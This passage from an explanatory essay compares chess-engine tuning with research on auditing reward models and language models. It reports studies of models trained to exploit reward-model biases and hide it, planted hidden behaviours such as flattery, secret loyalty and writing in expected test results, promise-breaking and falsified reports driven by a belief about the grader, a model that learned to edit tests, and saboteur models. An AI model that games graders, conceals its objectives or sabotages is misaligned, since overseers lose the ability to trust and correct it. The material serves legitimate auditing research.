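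A second approach looks for readable terms inside a network. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related features in an existing reward model. It tests these features by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data, which gives better evidence of what they represent than a label alone.

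The labels may be unreliable. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from a few such features. For a test of truthfulness, its ten most prominent features included one labelled as untrue remarks, which makes sense, and one labelled as joking and pranks. Only four of the ten were directly related to judging whether a statement is correct. In Stockfish, the programmer defined the term before the tuner set its weight, whereas here somebody has to guess the meaning of a feature that already exists.

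### Scoring every one-token answer

Most reward models have no named terms, so Christian, Kirk and colleagues examined their scores directly. They had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary is about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

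Two reward models from the same developer produced noticeably different rankings. The one built on Gemma put forms of "love" at the top, and the one built on Llama put "freedom" there. The rankings differed more at the bottom, where the Gemma model put mainly slurs and words for violence and the Llama model put mainly fragments of computer code. Both also placed some words for minority groups near the bottom.

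Christian and colleagues suspect that this last result is a by-product of training against harmful answers. If such words appear mostly in rejected answers, a reward model can learn to penalize the words themselves. They did not test this explanation by changing the training data. SlowChess's bonus for knights on the edge of the board may have a similar origin.

The researchers also compared the scores with human choices from a website where people vote on which of two things they rank higher. The site had 12,515 users and about 1.8 million votes. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which Gomboc and colleagues had used to tune Crafty:

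| Comparison | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Human ranking and a reward model | 0.29 |
| Two different reward models | 0.55 |

Out of some 7,500 items, people ranked "Universe" first and the models ranked it around 320th. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th. The voters were volunteers and probably not representative of any wider population, so I would not read much into a τ of 0.29 by itself.

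The difference between the two figures is more informative, because all ten models scored well on the same benchmark. Reward models with similar benchmark scores can evidently rank the same things differently, just as engines with equal Elo can have different styles.

Two further results are reasons not to read the scores as one scale from good to bad. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead of the greatest, the order did not simply reverse, and some words scored well on both questions. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive each word is, this held in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

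These results are limited because reward models learn mostly from full answers, and one-token answers are unusual. Some of the scores may therefore be extrapolations, like Texel's bonus for a king on a square it almost never reaches. There are too many longer answers to score them all, so the researchers used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring ones. For the Gemma model, two asterisks followed by "LIFE." scored 9.4, while the best single tokens scored about 4.6. The asterisks mark bold type, so part of that score may be for formatting.

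The split between "love" and "freedom" extended beyond one question. Christian and colleagues (2026) tested 54 versions of the prompt and used lists of words that psychologists had already sorted. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The same split appeared in the Llama and Gemma language models before anyone had turned them into reward models. When the researchers trained their own reward models with identical preference data and settings, the difference was surprisingly durable.

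Engine programmers also found that starting values affect the result. KnightCap did far worse when all its pieces started at the value of a pawn, and a tuner that can't separate the effects of two terms gives them different weights depending on where it starts. An auditor who checks only the preference data will miss whatever the reward model retains from its starting weights.

### Looking for a hidden objective

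Engine programmers usually found odd weights by accident and could only guess at the cause. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do, and three of them found out.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain how the planting works in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model first reads synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or for needless decimal places. Further training rewards it for answers that exploit all but five of these biases. The replicated model exploited those five too, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. A last stage trains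 it not to confess.

The replication used a different base model, Llama 3.3, and a simpler training method. Before the last stage of training, an automated questioner could get the model to reveal what it was doing. Afterwards it almost never could, even when it had been given the secret. Having the model write the user's next message also failed, as did having it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. Marks and colleagues had obtained revealing text with these two indirect methods in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, so a tool that worked before can fail after a small change in training.

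The replication did find a possible lead inside the network, a sparse feature that became active when the model cited a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The feature was also active on the documents that had described the biases. But in the original Llama model, it responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers did not run their own auditing game, so they were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team uncover the hidden objective.

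AI agents have since played the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post by researchers at Anthropic, reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised this to 42%. The most useful tools were those for searching the training data and looking inside the network. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so success rates may be lower on new cases.

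The results of a larger test are less favourable to looking inside models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

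| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Altering the network's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the network's internals. Tools that do use the internals helped on the easiest models and did slightly more harm than good on those with the strongest training against confession. The last tool in the table made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those false admissions.

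The auditing agent often failed even when it had the right evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. Its sparse features pointed to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Tesauro could recognise a race detector in his network because he knew what a race was, but an auditor without the right hypothesis lacks that kind of prior knowledge.

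The way the developers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. A behaviour that nobody planted might be even harder to find, since narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces.

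These audits support the lesson from game engines that interpreting learned preferences requires the training data as well as the weights.

### Behaviour that depends on the grader

Some preferences may not show up until circumstances change. If a castled king always comes with its pawn shelter, the games don't show which of the two an engine values. The same problem arises with a language model if the grader (whatever scores its answers in training) always rewards what the developers want. A model that tries to do what the developers want will then behave like what researchers call a reward-seeking model, which tries to score well with the grader.

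Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy on thousands of synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and the users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If R is the share of programs written in the first style, the measure is

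ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

where R₁ comes from the copy that believes the grader wants that style and R₂ from the other copy. A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. The contrast is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it.

The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests. Its base model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think the training did not fully overcome this.

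They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little. The shift toward the grader was clear in some tests and doubtful in others.

A second experiment replaced code style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise, with the measure worked out from the percentages:

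| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had seen any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though the same documents described the leadership as wanting the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

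Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. The model used one code style 86 percentage points more often when it believed the grader wanted that style. Before the training, the difference was 33 points. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

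The comparisons between stages are more reliable than any single figure. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than the others, the model would lean towards the grader at every stage, but that would not explain why the lean grew. For a similar reason, TD-Gammon's scores were reliable for comparing two plays of the same roll. But the evidence for growth comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

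This is the strongest support so far for the lesson that some preferences appear only in behaviour. It also has no equivalent in chess. Stockfish's play depends on how its developers tuned it, but the engine contains no representation of them, and telling it what they reward would not change its moves.

### Where auditing is easier, and where it is harder

Auditors of language models have some advantages over engine programmers, mainly that they can often change one thing at a time. In chess, moving a pinned queen to safety also puts the king in check, but deleting a user's opinion from a prompt leaves the poem or proof unchanged. Gaebler and colleagues scored sycophancy and discrimination using pairs of prompts that differ in one thing, because a single answer can't show whether the model would have agreed without seeing the user's opinion.

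Auditors can also produce as many test cases as they want, and they can train models with known faults to test whether their methods work. Pálsson and Björnsson did something similar when they left bishop pairs out of Stockfish's training, but AuditBench did it for 14 behaviours. The methods sometimes succeed under fairly realistic conditions. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. Five models is a small sample, though, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

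The obstacles are at least as large. Chess players broadly agree on a list of terms, even if they argue about the weights, but nobody has such a list for good answers. The 329 items came from one company's document, and a language model could use any behaviour they leave out to raise its reward without improving. Gaebler and colleagues trained on the best of a fixed set of answers, so they don't know what would happen if a model could search for new ways to score well.

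The space of inputs is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are more possible 23-token answers than the 10¹²⁰ lines of chess that Shannon estimated. Most of those answers are gibberish, just as most of the lines are absurd. But the training data for chess come from games that resemble the ones the engine will play, whereas a language model's users may ask it for anything.

These studies examined reward models and finished language models, but not the value functions that some methods use during training. It is still unknown whether a value function's errors cancel between similar answers, as TD-Gammon's did between similar positions. An auditor would also need to know the rewards that go with the value function, since it can rank two states in the wrong order and still lead to the right choice.

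The last obstacle doesn't arise with game engines, which play the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and sided with the users, in one case because the model expected graders to reward that. The researchers therefore used training to give the models these beliefs. They are not sure this will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that its beliefs were altered. Their list of unsolved questions, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, begins with whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align. The argument that it is harder is strongest for a model that pleases its overseers now in order to do something else later.
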